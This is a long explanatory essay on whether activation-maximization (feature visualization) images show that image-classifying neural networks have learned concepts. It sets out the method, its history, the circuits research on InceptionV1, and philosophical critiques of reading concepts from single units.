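# Do activation maximization images show that a neural network has learned a concept?

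## How activation maximization makes an image, and what having a concept would mean

Activation maximization, often called feature visualization, is a method for studying what a neural network responds to. A researcher picks one part of a trained network, starts from some image, and changes the image in small steps so that the chosen part responds more and more strongly. The final image is a clue to what that part detects. Researchers have mostly used the method on networks that classify photographs.

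People disagree about how much the images show. When the image for some part of a network seems full of airplane wings, for example, some researchers conclude that the network has learned what a wing is. Others reply that the picture depends on the image the researcher started from, and that viewers notice the wings and overlook the rest. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter that explains the method, warns that these images "do not prove that a unit has learned a certain concept".

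### Classifiers, layers and units

An image classifier is a program that takes in a photograph and returns a score for every label on a fixed list. The photograph enters as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), so a picture 200 pixels on a side is 120,000 numbers. These pass through a series of layers, each made up of many units called neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. The last layer's outputs are the scores.

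A training algorithm sets the weights. It compares the network's scores with the correct labels on a large collection of photographs and repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Much of the research on activation maximization uses networks trained on ImageNet. The 2013 competition version of this collection had 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes.

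Many image classifiers are convolutional: each layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. The grid of results from one filter is a channel. Deep Learning with Python's *Interpreting what ConvNets learn* examines a small classifier of cats and dogs whose first layer has 32 channels, each a grid of 178 by 178 numbers. One of these channels appears to detect diagonal edges. Later layers work on the outputs of earlier ones and respond to more complicated patterns, such as textures, parts of objects and whole objects.

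A unit is the part of the network a researcher chooses to study, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given image. A unit can be a single neuron, which is one filter at one position, or a whole channel, where the filter's results are averaged or summed over all positions. It can also be a class score in the last layer, or a direction in a layer, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons. Channels are a popular choice, partly because there are fewer of them than neurons. A network can have millions of neurons, while *Learned Features* counts a little over 5,000 channels in the convolutional layers of Inception V1, an ImageNet classifier also called GoogLeNet.

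### The algorithm

The procedure itself is short.

1. Choose a unit, and write $a(x)$ for its activation on an image $x$.
2. Choose a source image $x_0$, either random noise or a photograph.
3. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels. The gradient has one entry for every number in the image, and each entry gives the rate at which the activation would change if that number alone went up slightly.
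4. Move every number a little in the direction that raises the activation. A pixel might become slightly brighter, or slightly greener.
5. Put the new image through the network and go back to step 3, until the activation is high enough or a set number of steps has passed.

Step 3 uses backpropagation, the same calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

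With nothing else added, the loop tends to end in fine-grained noise. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, show an image optimized for the "bell pepper" output of an ImageNet classifier. The network does classify it as a bell pepper, but no person would. Researchers therefore add a regularizer, which is any penalty, transformation or image model that steers the result towards pictures people can read. When the regularizer is a penalty $R(x)$, the researcher is looking for

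$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big]$$

that is, the image for which activation minus penalty is largest. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Each pass through the loop then applies the update rule

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon \left( \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \lambda \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t} \right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the step size. Some regularizers have no convenient formula to differentiate. In that case the researcher can simply do something to the image at every step, such as blurring it slightly. Nguyen and colleagues write this as $x_{t+1} = r(x_t) + \varepsilon\, \partial a(x_t)/\partial x_t$, with $r$ standing for the blur.

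A neuron in the first layer gives a simple example. Before applying its fixed function, the neuron computes a weighted sum, $a(x) = w \cdot x$, so the gradient is $w$ for every image. Without a penalty, the image would grow in the direction of $w$ forever. With a penalty on the squared pixel values, $R(x) = \lVert x \rVert^2$, the optimum is where $w - 2\lambda x = 0$, which gives $x^* = w / 2\lambda$. The optimized image is therefore a scaled copy of the neuron's filter. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) makes the same observation for images of a fixed overall size.

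For deeper units, by contrast, the gradient differs from one image to the next, and the activation can have many separate peaks. The loop climbs towards a peak it can reach from the source image, which may not be the highest. It may therefore produce a different image from the one the formula specifies.

### Where the method came from, and what the researcher decides

The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. The obvious counterpart for a neural network is to run a large collection of photographs through it and keep those that activate a unit most, which researchers call dataset examples. Erhan and colleagues noted that someone still has to work out what the top examples have in common, and that often only part of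 each picture causes the response. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch may be responding to the bird or to the branch. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds that searching the collection takes a lot of computation, and that the collection may not contain the informative images.

Erhan and colleagues proposed optimizing the image instead, and named the method activation maximization. They used small networks trained without labels on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. They started from random pixels, rescaled the image after every step to the average magnitude of the training images, and stopped when the activation no longer rose by much. For each unit, they did this from nine random starts and kept the image that produced the highest activation.

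Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied activation maximization to ImageNet classifiers. They maximized a class score with a penalty on squared pixel values, starting from an image of all zeros. Because they had subtracted the average training image from the network's training data, the all-zero image represented that average, which they added back at the end. A classifier's final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, so a class can gain probability merely because the scores of other classes fall. For that reason, they maximized the raw score. They also tried maximizing the probability, but found the results less visually prominent.

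Activation maximization images reached a wide public in 2015, when three Google engineers published *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), which described what became known as DeepDream. They produced images of bananas from random noise, but they also started from photographs and paintings and changed them to strengthen a whole layer's activations at once. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) gives the objective for a layer as its squared activations. The gradient of a squared activation is $2a \, \partial a / \partial x$, so the neurons that already respond to the photograph have the most influence on the next step. This strengthens faint resemblances, so a cloud that looks a little like a bird becomes a detailed bird.

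These recipes differ a good deal, as does the one in the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*.

| Recipe | Unit | Source image | Regularizer | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erhan and colleagues | hidden neuron | random pixels, nine tries | rescaling to the magnitude of the training images | until the activation levels off |
| Simonyan and colleagues | class score | all zeros | penalty on squared pixel values | to a local optimum |
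| Olah and colleagues | mostly channels | random noise | random shifts, scalings and rotations | 2,560, at a learning rate of 0.05 |
| Deep Learning with Python | channel | random noise close to grey | none | 30, of size 10 |

The researcher chooses the unit, the source image, the regularizer and its strength, the step size and the stopping point. The result also depends on the random seed, a number that determines the noise in the source image and any random shifts during optimization. Two people studying the same unit of the same network can make different choices and get different images.

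Some decisions are easier to miss. Erhan and colleagues chose one result out of nine. Olah and colleagues adjusted the image's spatial frequencies and decorrelated colors instead of its raw pixels, and got quite different visualizations. The textbook code stretches the finished values into a displayable range and crops 25 pixels from each edge before anyone sees the image. Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization* points out that researchers also repeatedly adjust the procedure itself and keep the changes that make the pictures more intelligible to them. It classes this as exploratory work, useful for suggesting hypotheses about a unit but not for confirming them.

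Recent papers apply the same loop to more kinds of unit. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the objective above with the summed activations of several neurons that contribute to one prediction. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as combinations of a few features at a time. *Probing the Probes* (2025) derives a direction from example images of a concept such as "boat" or "horse", then optimizes random images until the layer's activations point as closely as possible in that direction. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) includes a network with random, untrained weights as a control, to check that the patterns in its images come from training. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph to show what a unit responds to in that picture.

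### A picture of wings

Suppose a researcher runs activation maximization on one channel in a late layer of an ImageNet classifier, starting from noise. The resulting image shows long pale shapes that taper towards one end, at several angles on a blue background. A few of them join a rounded body, and between them are unrecognizable stripes and smudges. Most people say the image shows "airplane wings", but it is consistent with at least five accounts of what the channel responds to.

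- The unit detects wings. It would respond to a wing in any setting, including a detached one on a hangar floor.
- It detects long thin bars, and railings and ski poles would do nearly as well.
- It detects whole airplanes. The picture could still consist mostly of wings, because adding more local pieces is an easier way to raise an activation than composing one coherent object. Nguyen and colleagues describe images for the "bell pepper" output with several pieces of pepper scattered about and no single whole one.
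- It detects objects against blue sky, so that kites and masts would also count.
- It responds to a mixture of unrelated things, wings among them, and this run happened to bring out the wings. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. Olah and colleagues found one in GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies.

Ordinary photographs do not easily separate these accounts, because wings, bars, airplanes and sky so often appear together. Olah and colleagues describe a real case of this problem, a GoogLeNet neuron whose optimized image looks like the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. When they generated several deliberately varied images for the neuron, some had no eyes, and fur texture became the better description. The dataset examples broadly supported that description, and one of them was a spoon similar to fur in color and texture.

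### What it takes to have a concept

Deciding among the five accounts would tell us what the unit responds to, but not whether that amounts to a concept. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, avoids that dispute by asking what concepts do. Someone who has a concept can tell fairly reliably which things it applies to, and can use it to carry out certain tasks. For example, a child has learned addition if she can correctly solve moderately difficult sums she has never seen before. She may have learned it only partly, and fail when one of the numbers is negative.

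From these two roles Freiesleben derives two conditions. A part U of a model represents a learned concept C if both hold:

1. Coactivation: U responds when the model receives instances of C. For this to mean much, U must also stay quiet otherwise.
2. Functional role: removing or manipulating U takes away or changes the work that C does in the model's predictions.

"Represents" has its scientific sense here, as when the variable $m$ in Newton's law of gravitation represents mass, and doesn't imply a mind. Freiesleben also allows that most representation is approximate, so the unit could miss a few wings and still represent the concept.

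For the unit in the example, coactivation means that its activation is high on photographs with wings and low on photographs without them. Testing its functional role requires an intervention, such as silencing the unit, which is called ablation. The network should then get worse at tasks where recognizing wings helps, perhaps telling an airliner from an airship.

Coactivation leaves open whether a network has learned a concept's meaning. A distinction that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege separates a concept's extension, the collection of things that fall under it, from its meaning, which is what someone knows when they grasp it. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) applies this distinction to neural networks. People label training photographs using the meaning of a word, but the network receives only the labelled instances, which are part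 of the extension. Räz discusses a network that learned to classify scenes such as "airfield" and "hangar", in which other researchers had found what they took to be an airplane detector. Räz remarks that where people see a plane, the network may be registering a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

Wings raise the same difficulty. If every wing in the available photographs is a long tapering surface attached to a tube, then "wing" and "long tapering surface attached to a tube" pick out the same pictures, and no measurement of coactivation on those pictures can separate them. For a network to have the meaning, Räz also requires it to represent some of the relations between the concept and others. For example, a cat is an animal and usually has fur and four legs, and a wing is part of an airplane and usually one of a pair. Räz looks for signs of such relations in concepts that help to predict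 several classes, so it would be some evidence if the unit contributed to the scores for both airliners and warplanes.

Discussions of these images often conflate three claims. The first is that the network uses information about wings, meaning that adding wings to a photograph or removing them changes its predictions. The second is that the network has a concept of a wing. On Freiesleben's definition, this requires some part of the network to meet both conditions. That part can be composed of smaller ones, so it could be a pattern spread over hundreds of neurons. The third claim is that this one unit represents the concept by itself.

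The third claim implies the second, and the second implies the first, but not the reverse. A network might use the grey edge of a wing as one cue among thousands without having any part that sorts wings from everything else. Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn some human concepts, along with others that people do not use, but he finds the evidence that single units represent them very weak. An optimized image comes from one unit, so it bears most directly on the third claim, which is the hardest to establish. If a researcher silenced the supposed wing unit and the network still recognized airliners as well as before, that would be evidence against the claim that the unit represents wings, but the network might still have a concept of a wing somewhere else.

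## The case that the images show learned concepts

Several of the researchers who trust these images most also developed the method. Chris Olah worked on it at Google and later at OpenAI, and the fullest statement of his group's view is *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about the classifier InceptionV1. The group believes that a typical unit responds to a property of the image that a person can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Where single neurons don't, they expect other directions in the layer to do so. A unit can be noisy and still count as detecting a property, but it has to respond to the property itself, not just to something that usually appears with it. This is a demanding version of Freiesleben's coactivation condition. They study functional role separately, by examining the weights that lead into and out of a unit.

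They call the claim speculative, base it on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, and acknowledge that many researchers are deeply skeptical.

### Shapes that nobody drew

If activation maximization starts from random noise and produces a picture of wings, the weights are the obvious source of the information about what a wing looks like. The noise contains no wings, and the training labels, such as "airliner" or "warplane", apply to whole photographs. Nobody outlined a wing for the network or told it that airplanes have them. Mordvintsev and colleagues presented it as surprising that networks trained only to tell images apart hold much of the information needed to generate them.

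The regularizer is the other possible source of what the images show. Mordvintsev and colleagues got poor results starting from noise until they added one that required neighboring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. But they applied the same requirement to every class, so it can explain why the images are smooth but not why one shows a banana and another a dumbbell.

A classifier could easily lack this information. In *Sensory Optimization*, an essay on the psychology of art, Evans (2019) points out that someone can tell zebras from horses by their stripes without being able to draw either animal. A network that relied on such shortcuts would presumably produce only stripes for "zebra". But optimized images for classes such as "dog" and "bird" do resemble animals, and Evans infers from this that the network "implicitly learns a model of how the animals look". His clearest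 examples come from favorable conditions, however. The network was specially trained to be robust, and the source images were random but matched the statistics of the training photographs.

The pictures can also go against what their makers expected. When Mordvintsev and colleagues optimized images for "dumbbell", the dumbbells came with a muscular arm attached. They suggest that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without someone holding it. Nobody was hoping to find an arm, so this result is hard to attribute to wishful viewing. However, the network had evidently learned a category that differs from the human one. An image for "airliner" might include a piece of runway for the same reason.

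All this is good evidence that the network has information about how wings look, but weaker evidence that one unit represents wings. The gradient that shapes the picture passes through every layer below the unit, so the picture depends on the weights of all those layers.

### Whether the knowledge extends to drawings

Evans also uses the images to ask whether people need a special capacity, evolved or taught, to understand stylized pictures, or whether ordinary object recognition is enough. An ImageNet classifier is a useful test case because it has seen very little art and was never trained to name what a drawing depicts. If such a network can produce and recognize stylized pictures, ordinary recognition may be enough for people too. The argument matters for wings because a unit that responds to a wing drawn in crayon can't be relying on the sheen of photographed metal.

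Evans compares optimized images to superstimuli, exaggerated artificial objects that animals react to more strongly than the real thing. He gives examples of networks going beyond photographs. DeepDream turned a photograph of meatballs into dogs' heads through changes so slight that the two pictures look alike from a distance. The artist Tom White had an algorithm search for abstract shapes that a network would label as everyday objects, and the results often look like those objects to people too. The network gave White's physical prints the same labels as the digital versions.

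Evans also made pictures with style transfer, a technique that optimizes an image to combine the content of one picture with the textures of another. It looks for

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; \big[\, \alpha L_c(x, x_c) + \beta L_s(x, x_s) \,\big]$$

Here $L_c$ measures how far the image's activations in a late layer are from those of the content picture $x_c$, and $L_s$ measures how far the correlations between its channels are from those of the style picture $x_s$. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between $L_c$ and $L_s$. Evans concludes from a dog rendered in crayon textures that the network can register a dog in textures unlike anything in its training.

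White's shapes support Evans better than the crayon dog does. Evans started the optimization from the photograph of the dog, so the dog that viewers see comes partly from there. The procedure also minimizes the distance between the network's activations for the two images, so the network responds similarly to both by design. A more direct test is to show a network paintings. Evans reports that YOLO, an object detector with no training on art, found people and a dog in some European paintings but labeled the people in another picture "stop sign" and "frisbee". He judges its overall performance fairly impressive but well below that of humans.

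He also concedes that optimized images are often incoherent, with lopsided faces and parts in odd places. One explanation he offers is that each convolutional neuron receives input from only part of the image. Another is that a network can do well on ImageNet without detecting whether an object is put together correctly. This incoherence weakens the images as evidence of a concept in Räz's sense, which includes relations such as a wing being one of a pair.

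Evans linked to the essay in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Neural nets as a model for how humans make and understand visual art* (2019), which drew seven comments, three of them his own replies. The commenters dispute the essay's claims about art, but nobody debates whether the images show concepts such as wings. One commenter, Vaniver, thinks people understand stick figures because they have a history of using them to communicate, not simply because they generalize from ordinary vision. Evans replies that people also quickly pick up unfamiliar styles of abstract drawing.

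Charlie Steiner recalls that the 2015 pictures worked only after the researchers required them to have the statistics of natural images, and that later pictures were prettier. His impression is that people had in effect trained DeepDream to make art by adjusting its settings until they liked the output. Evans replies that the 2015 adjustment was very simple, unlike training on art, and that the first pictures were already impressive. Evans is right that a smoothness rule contains nothing specific to dogs. But a weaker version of Steiner's point still bears on the images as evidence, since people who adjust a procedure until its pictures look good will tend to end up with pictures of recognizable things.

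### A snout, some fur or a dog's head

Photographs alone may not show what causes a response, as with the bird on its branch. According to *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, optimization separates what causes a response from what merely appears alongside the cause.

In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah illustrates this with unit 4b:409 of InceptionV1, which is channel 409 in the layer mixed4b. The photographs that activate the unit are consistent with it detecting dog heads, but Olah asks how anyone can rule out two alternatives. The unit might detect only snouts but have a large receptive field, which is the area of the image that can influence a neuron. The photographs would then show whole heads because snouts are attached to them. Or the unit might detect a kind of fur that grows only on heads.

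These accounts predict different optimized images. If the unit detected only snouts, adding an eye would not raise its activation, so the gradient would not push the optimization toward drawing one. The image should then show snouts surrounded by leftover noise. A fur detector should produce an expanse of fur. A dog head detector should produce a snout, eyes and fur in roughly their normal arrangement. Olah finds that the image shows such a combination "in a global structure" and concludes that the unit detects something more like a dog's head.

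Olah and colleagues argue that an optimized image establishes a causal link, because everything in it was put there to make the neuron respond more. This is a strong reason to reject the snout account. The image helps less with narrower questions. Wolves and foxes also have snouts, eyes and fur in that arrangement, and Olah's example doesn't show that the unit would respond less to them.

The principle also depends on the regularizer. *Feature Visualization* warns that strong regularizers can bring misleading correlations back. If the regularizer is an image model trained on photographs, it may add eyes beside every snout because photographs show them together, whether or not the unit responds to eyes. The causal argument is therefore strongest with weak regularizers, such as small random shifts of the image.

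If everything in the wing unit's image is there because it raised the activation, then the blue background and the unrecognizable stripes raised it too. Someone who treats the wings as a cause of the response therefore needs a reason for not treating the blue background as one.

Producing several images of the same unit can help. *Feature Visualization* optimizes them together and adds a term that rewards differences between them. For each image $a$, the method first builds a table $G_a$, called a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels $i$ and $j$ in a layer is active at the same positions:

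$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} \text{layer}[x,y,i] \cdot \text{layer}[x,y,j]$$

It then writes each table out as one long list of numbers, $v_a$, and measures how similar the lists are for every pair of images:

$$D = - \sum_{a \neq b} \frac{v_a \cdot v_b}{\lVert v_a \rVert \, \lVert v_b \rVert}$$

The fraction is largest when two images have the same mix of textures, so maximizing $D$ along with the activation pushes the images apart. For one unit in a late layer, this produced several types of ball. If varied images for the wing unit all contained tapering surfaces but only some had a blue background, the sky would seem much less necessary to the stimulus. According to the article, maximizing $D$ can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes.

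### Curves, cars and the connections between units

Defenders of this view rarely rely on an image alone. Their best-documented case is a family of units in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each unit responds most strongly to a different orientation. Olah and colleagues list seven lines of evidence that these units detect curves.

1. Optimized images for the units reliably show curves.
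2. The ImageNet photographs that activate a unit strongly contain curves at the expected angle. Moderate activations tend to go with less perfect curves or curves at a slightly different angle.
3. Artificial curves activate the units across a range of backgrounds, provided the angle is about right. Straight lines and sharp corners do not activate them strongly.
4. As the researchers rotated a photograph, the activation of one unit faded and that of the next one rose. Together the units cover all 360 degrees.
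5. The weights leading into a unit amount to a recognizable method for finding curves. Inputs from simpler curve detectors with a similar orientation have positive weights laid out along the arc, while inputs from those with the opposite orientation have negative weights.
6. Units in later layers use the curve detectors to find things that contain curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. The researchers wrote their own weights according to the same method, and the resulting artificial units behaved much like the originals.

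*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) presents the handmade version and shows that it approximates the natural units over a range of radii and orientations.

These lines of evidence can be used to check one another. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of the units, 3b:379, show clocks, so someone who saw only the photographs could conclude that it detects clocks. But drawings of curves without clocks activate it too, some at 24 standard deviations above its average. Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the activations, by whether they contained a curve, an imperfect curve, a curve facing another way or none of these. The groups were clearly separated by activation.

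Still, curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the unit's total activation on ImageNet. The team attributed the rest to labeling errors, including faint curves that a person misses, and to noisy images that activate the unit.

The case for curve detectors is strong, though only one of its seven parts is an optimized image. It shows that a natural reading of such an image can be correct, but not how often this is true for units in late layers, where a wing detector would be. Olah and colleagues describe curves as lying between features that nearly everyone accepts, such as edges, and features that many researchers doubt, such as ears and faces. They also say that some of their tests take much more work for complex objects. A few lines of code can draw a curve at any angle, whereas for dogs' heads they suggest rendering a three-dimensional model from different viewpoints.

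For complex objects, "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" relies more on the connections between units. A unit in the layer mixed4c appears to detect cars. It takes input from units that appear to detect windows and wheels, and its weights make it respond to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. People had named these units by looking at images and photographs. If they had only projected the names onto the units, it would be hard to explain why the weights match the layout of a car. Equivalent evidence for a supposed wing unit would be an airliner unit whose weights make it respond when the wing unit is active on either side of a fuselage.

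Similarly, the network detects dogs' heads through separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other over several layers, then combine in units that respond to either direction. Detecting any jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been simpler. Olah also said in his talk that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

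In the car example, the network's next layer spreads the information about cars over several units that mostly detect dogs, an arrangement Olah and colleagues call superposition. A researcher looking for a single car unit in that layer would not find one, even though the network still has the information.

In 2020, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including roughly 80% of those in the early layers, which detect simple patterns. The group had also seen curve detectors in several other networks, including AlexNet and VGG19, though it called its evidence that different networks learn the same features anecdotal.

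### Work since 2020

Later research on InceptionV1 supports the finding about curves but weakens the case for looking for concepts in single neurons. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to five early layers and found curve detectors for orientations that no neuron covered. One neuron that responded to curves at two very different angles split mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and a weaker one that responded to both angles. The weaker one faded further as Gorton made the autoencoder sparser. She presents these as examples from a very early study and gives no systematic count. She still used optimized images to isolate what causes a feature to respond, alongside photographs sampled from ten levels of activation.

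Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that both the neurons and Gorton's features are fragments of a single structure. They searched for small groups of directions instead of single ones, and found a group that responds to curves of every orientation. As a drawn curve rotates, the group's combined activation moves around a closed loop, and its position on the loop corresponds to the curve's orientation. If they are right, InceptionV1 does represent curves, but no single neuron does so alone. A supposed wing unit could likewise be part of a larger representation of wings.

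In the same paper, researchers applied activation maximization to places within such a group. One group in DINOv3, a recent vision model trained without labels, covers cabbages and cauliflowers. As the researchers moved the target from one end of this group to the other, the optimized images changed smoothly from leaves to florets. Photographs from the same regions showed the same vegetables.

DINOv3 is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and lets all the patches exchange information from the first layer on. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) tried the method on another transformer, ViT-B/16, and on three convolutional networks. They adjusted the image's spatial frequencies for 1,000 steps, with random shifts, scalings and rotations. For the "monarch butterfly" output, all four networks produced textured orange-and-black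 wings, but the transformer's images were more abstract and diffuse, without clear boundaries. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to its architecture, but also note that larger models seem to give more abstract images. Because ViT-B/16 has about 86 million parameters and the smallest of the other networks has about 4 million, comparing these four networks can't separate the effect of architecture from that of size.

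The butterfly wings show that recognizable parts can appear in images from quite different kinds of network. But the wings come from maximizing a class output, so they are evidence about what the network associates with monarchs, not about a unit for wings. Zhu and Cangelosi also show that an activation can rise without any wings appearing. They made only very small changes to each pixel in photographs of ladybugs, raising the butterfly score until the networks classified the pictures as monarch butterflies, even though a person would still see ladybugs.

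The closest real counterpart to the airplane example uses no optimized images. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a classifier to sort photographs into 70 families of aircraft, extracted 8,192 features from its last stage and examined the image patches that activated them most. Some features corresponded largely to landing gear, cockpits or the struts between a biplane's wings. The aircraft labels named only the type of plane, so these features give some independent support to the argument about shapes that nobody drew. But the feature that best matched wings responded to areas around the wings and engines of one airliner, the Boeing 747. Other features mixed parts, such as the fairings under a wing and various regions of the fuselage.

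Concern about mere correlation has also led to a method that uses no optimized image. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) starts with a blank white picture, strengthens one feature inside a vision network, and has an attached language model describe what it receives. Because the picture is blank, it contains no sky or fuselage that might happen to appear alongside a wing.

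### What the defenders concede

*Feature Visualization* concludes that the method by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" and presents it as one building block to combine with other tools. The paper also acknowledges that an accurate image can mislead by showing only one of the things a unit responds to, and that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

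The later work includes similar concessions. Olah and colleagues allow that other stimuli may activate the curve detectors, but argue from seven lines of evidence that any such stimuli must be rare or have weaker effects. Olah says in his talk that no one understands any non-trivial neural network. Five years later, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) still called for more work on understanding InceptionV1 as a whole.

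Olah and colleagues consider an optimized image together with dataset examples "already quite a strong argument" about what a unit detects. The image shows what causes the unit to activate, and the dataset photographs show how it behaves in practice and whether it also responds to something else. By that standard, calling a unit a wing detector would require both an optimized image of wings and photographs from across the unit's range of activations.

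## The case that the images alone show too little

Critics of these images mostly accept that they reflect something in the network. They object to concluding from a picture of wings that the unit detects wings. Some of their arguments are philosophical and would hold even if the optimization always found the image that activates the unit most. Others come from researchers who have seen persuasive pictures mislead their field.

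### A wing or a tube with bars

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined hearing a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but in a passage that Sacramento State's *Quine's Argument against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge* reproduces, Quine points out that the word could instead apply to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to a rabbit's attached parts. Because these are in view whenever a rabbit is, the speaker would agree to "gavagai" in the same situations whichever translation is right. Philosophers call this problem the indeterminacy of reference.

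Räz thinks that anyone who names a unit faces the same problem. He applies Quine's argument when he remarks that a network may register a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane. *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, used "a tube with wings" as the alternative description. He grants that with an optimized image, the viewer doesn't have to work out what a set of photographs has in common. But the viewer still has to decide what the image shows.

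Räz's example is easier to resolve than Quine's. A researcher could show the unit a polished pipe crossed by railings, and if the unit hardly responded, that would count against the tube account. Nobody has collected such evidence yet. More evidence of this kind wouldn't resolve Quine's example, because no photograph could distinguish a wing from a momentary stage of a wing.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why it matters what evidence researchers can collect, using an imagined program that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a masculine or feminine article for "the doctor". One neuron determines whether it chooses the masculine. In the imagined training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, so "doctor" and "male" describe the neuron equally well. If "doctor" is right, the program infers gender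 from profession, which could be an unfair bias, whereas if "male" is right, it only passes on the person's gender. Sentences about men with other jobs would help to decide between the two descriptions, but the training data has none.

If every wing in a photo collection belongs to an airplane, the photos may not show whether a unit detects wings or whole airplanes. Optimized images can show combinations that no photo in the collection contains, including wings without an airplane. But optimizing an image for a whole-airplane unit could also produce loose wings, since the process often repeats parts without assembling them.

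One reply to Quine's argument is that it applies to people as well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that Quine and Donald Davidson both held that there is no single correct way to determine what anyone means or believes. According to the philosopher Scott Soames, if Quine is right, Soames cannot accept as true even his own belief that his son Brian often spoke fondly of a pet rabbit called Bigwig. Hardly anyone would give up a belief like that, and an argument that applies equally to children and networks gives no special reason to doubt networks.

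The reply works against Quine's full argument but doesn't answer Räz's practical point, because a researcher with one optimized image has much less evidence than a parent does. The parent has heard the boy talk about rabbits for years and can ask him what he means, while the researcher knows only one way to make one unit respond.

It is also unclear what makes a description of a unit correct. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, ask why an internal state would represent cats rather than dogs or "cat-shaped things". The answer might depend on the inputs that cause the state, the outputs it leads to, its relations to other internal states or the training examples. These could support different descriptions of the wing unit. Any long tapering surface might activate it, while its only effect might be to raise the scores for aircraft. An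 optimized image is mostly evidence about inputs, so it can't establish which description is correct if outputs count too.

### The best of a bad lot

Scientists often accept the best available explanation of their evidence. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that the best of the explanations considered may still be false, because the true one may not be among them.

Räz applies this first to network dissection, the method that produced the supposed airplane detector. It compares the region of a photograph where a unit is active with regions labeled from a fixed list of concepts, and names the unit after the best match. If the right concept isn't on the list, the method can't find it. The best match can also be poor. Freiesleben points out that a unit qualified for a name if the two regions overlapped on 4% of their combined area, and that even the best published examples reached only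 about 30%. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". Some of them may respond to something not on the list, such as polished metal.

People can give an optimized image any name they like, so they aren't limited to the fixed list. Räz still sees a related problem, because the optimization may stop at a local maximum even though a very different image would activate the unit more. People also think of only a limited range of names, so the five accounts of the wing picture (wings, thin bars, whole airplanes, objects against sky, a mixture) may all be wrong.

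Olah and colleagues found units that nobody had thought to look for and that a list of familiar objects and textures would have missed. These units, called high-low frequency detectors, respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. They confused the researchers at first, who now think the units help the network find the edges of objects, especially against a blurred background.

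The discovery supports van Fraassen's worry, but the researchers made it by studying units closely, using optimized images among other tools. Olah and Jermyn's *Reflections on Qualitative Research* uses the same worry to argue for looking at pictures. They note that a nineteenth-century physicist trying to explain the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics, however carefully he tested his hypotheses. They think a young field must first find out which hypotheses to consider, and that pictures are better for this than single numbers. The bad lot argument should therefore make us less sure of "wing", but it is a poor reason to stop making images. As a modest precaution, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers report which explanations they allowed, so that readers can treat a short list as an assumption.

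### A striking picture is not a test

Freiesleben doubts that one picture can represent a unit, because the picture changes with the starting point and settings. He also suspects that viewers find the concepts they expect. The problem he considers most serious is that the picture contains no information about the unit's functional role.

Freiesleben is right about this because activation maximization follows the gradient from a unit inside the network back to the pixels, and nothing after the unit enters the calculation. If a researcher set every weight leading out of the wing unit to zero, the unit would have no influence on any prediction, but activation maximization would still produce the same picture. Freiesleben would be persuaded by a network whose units meet both of his conditions, coactivation and functional role.

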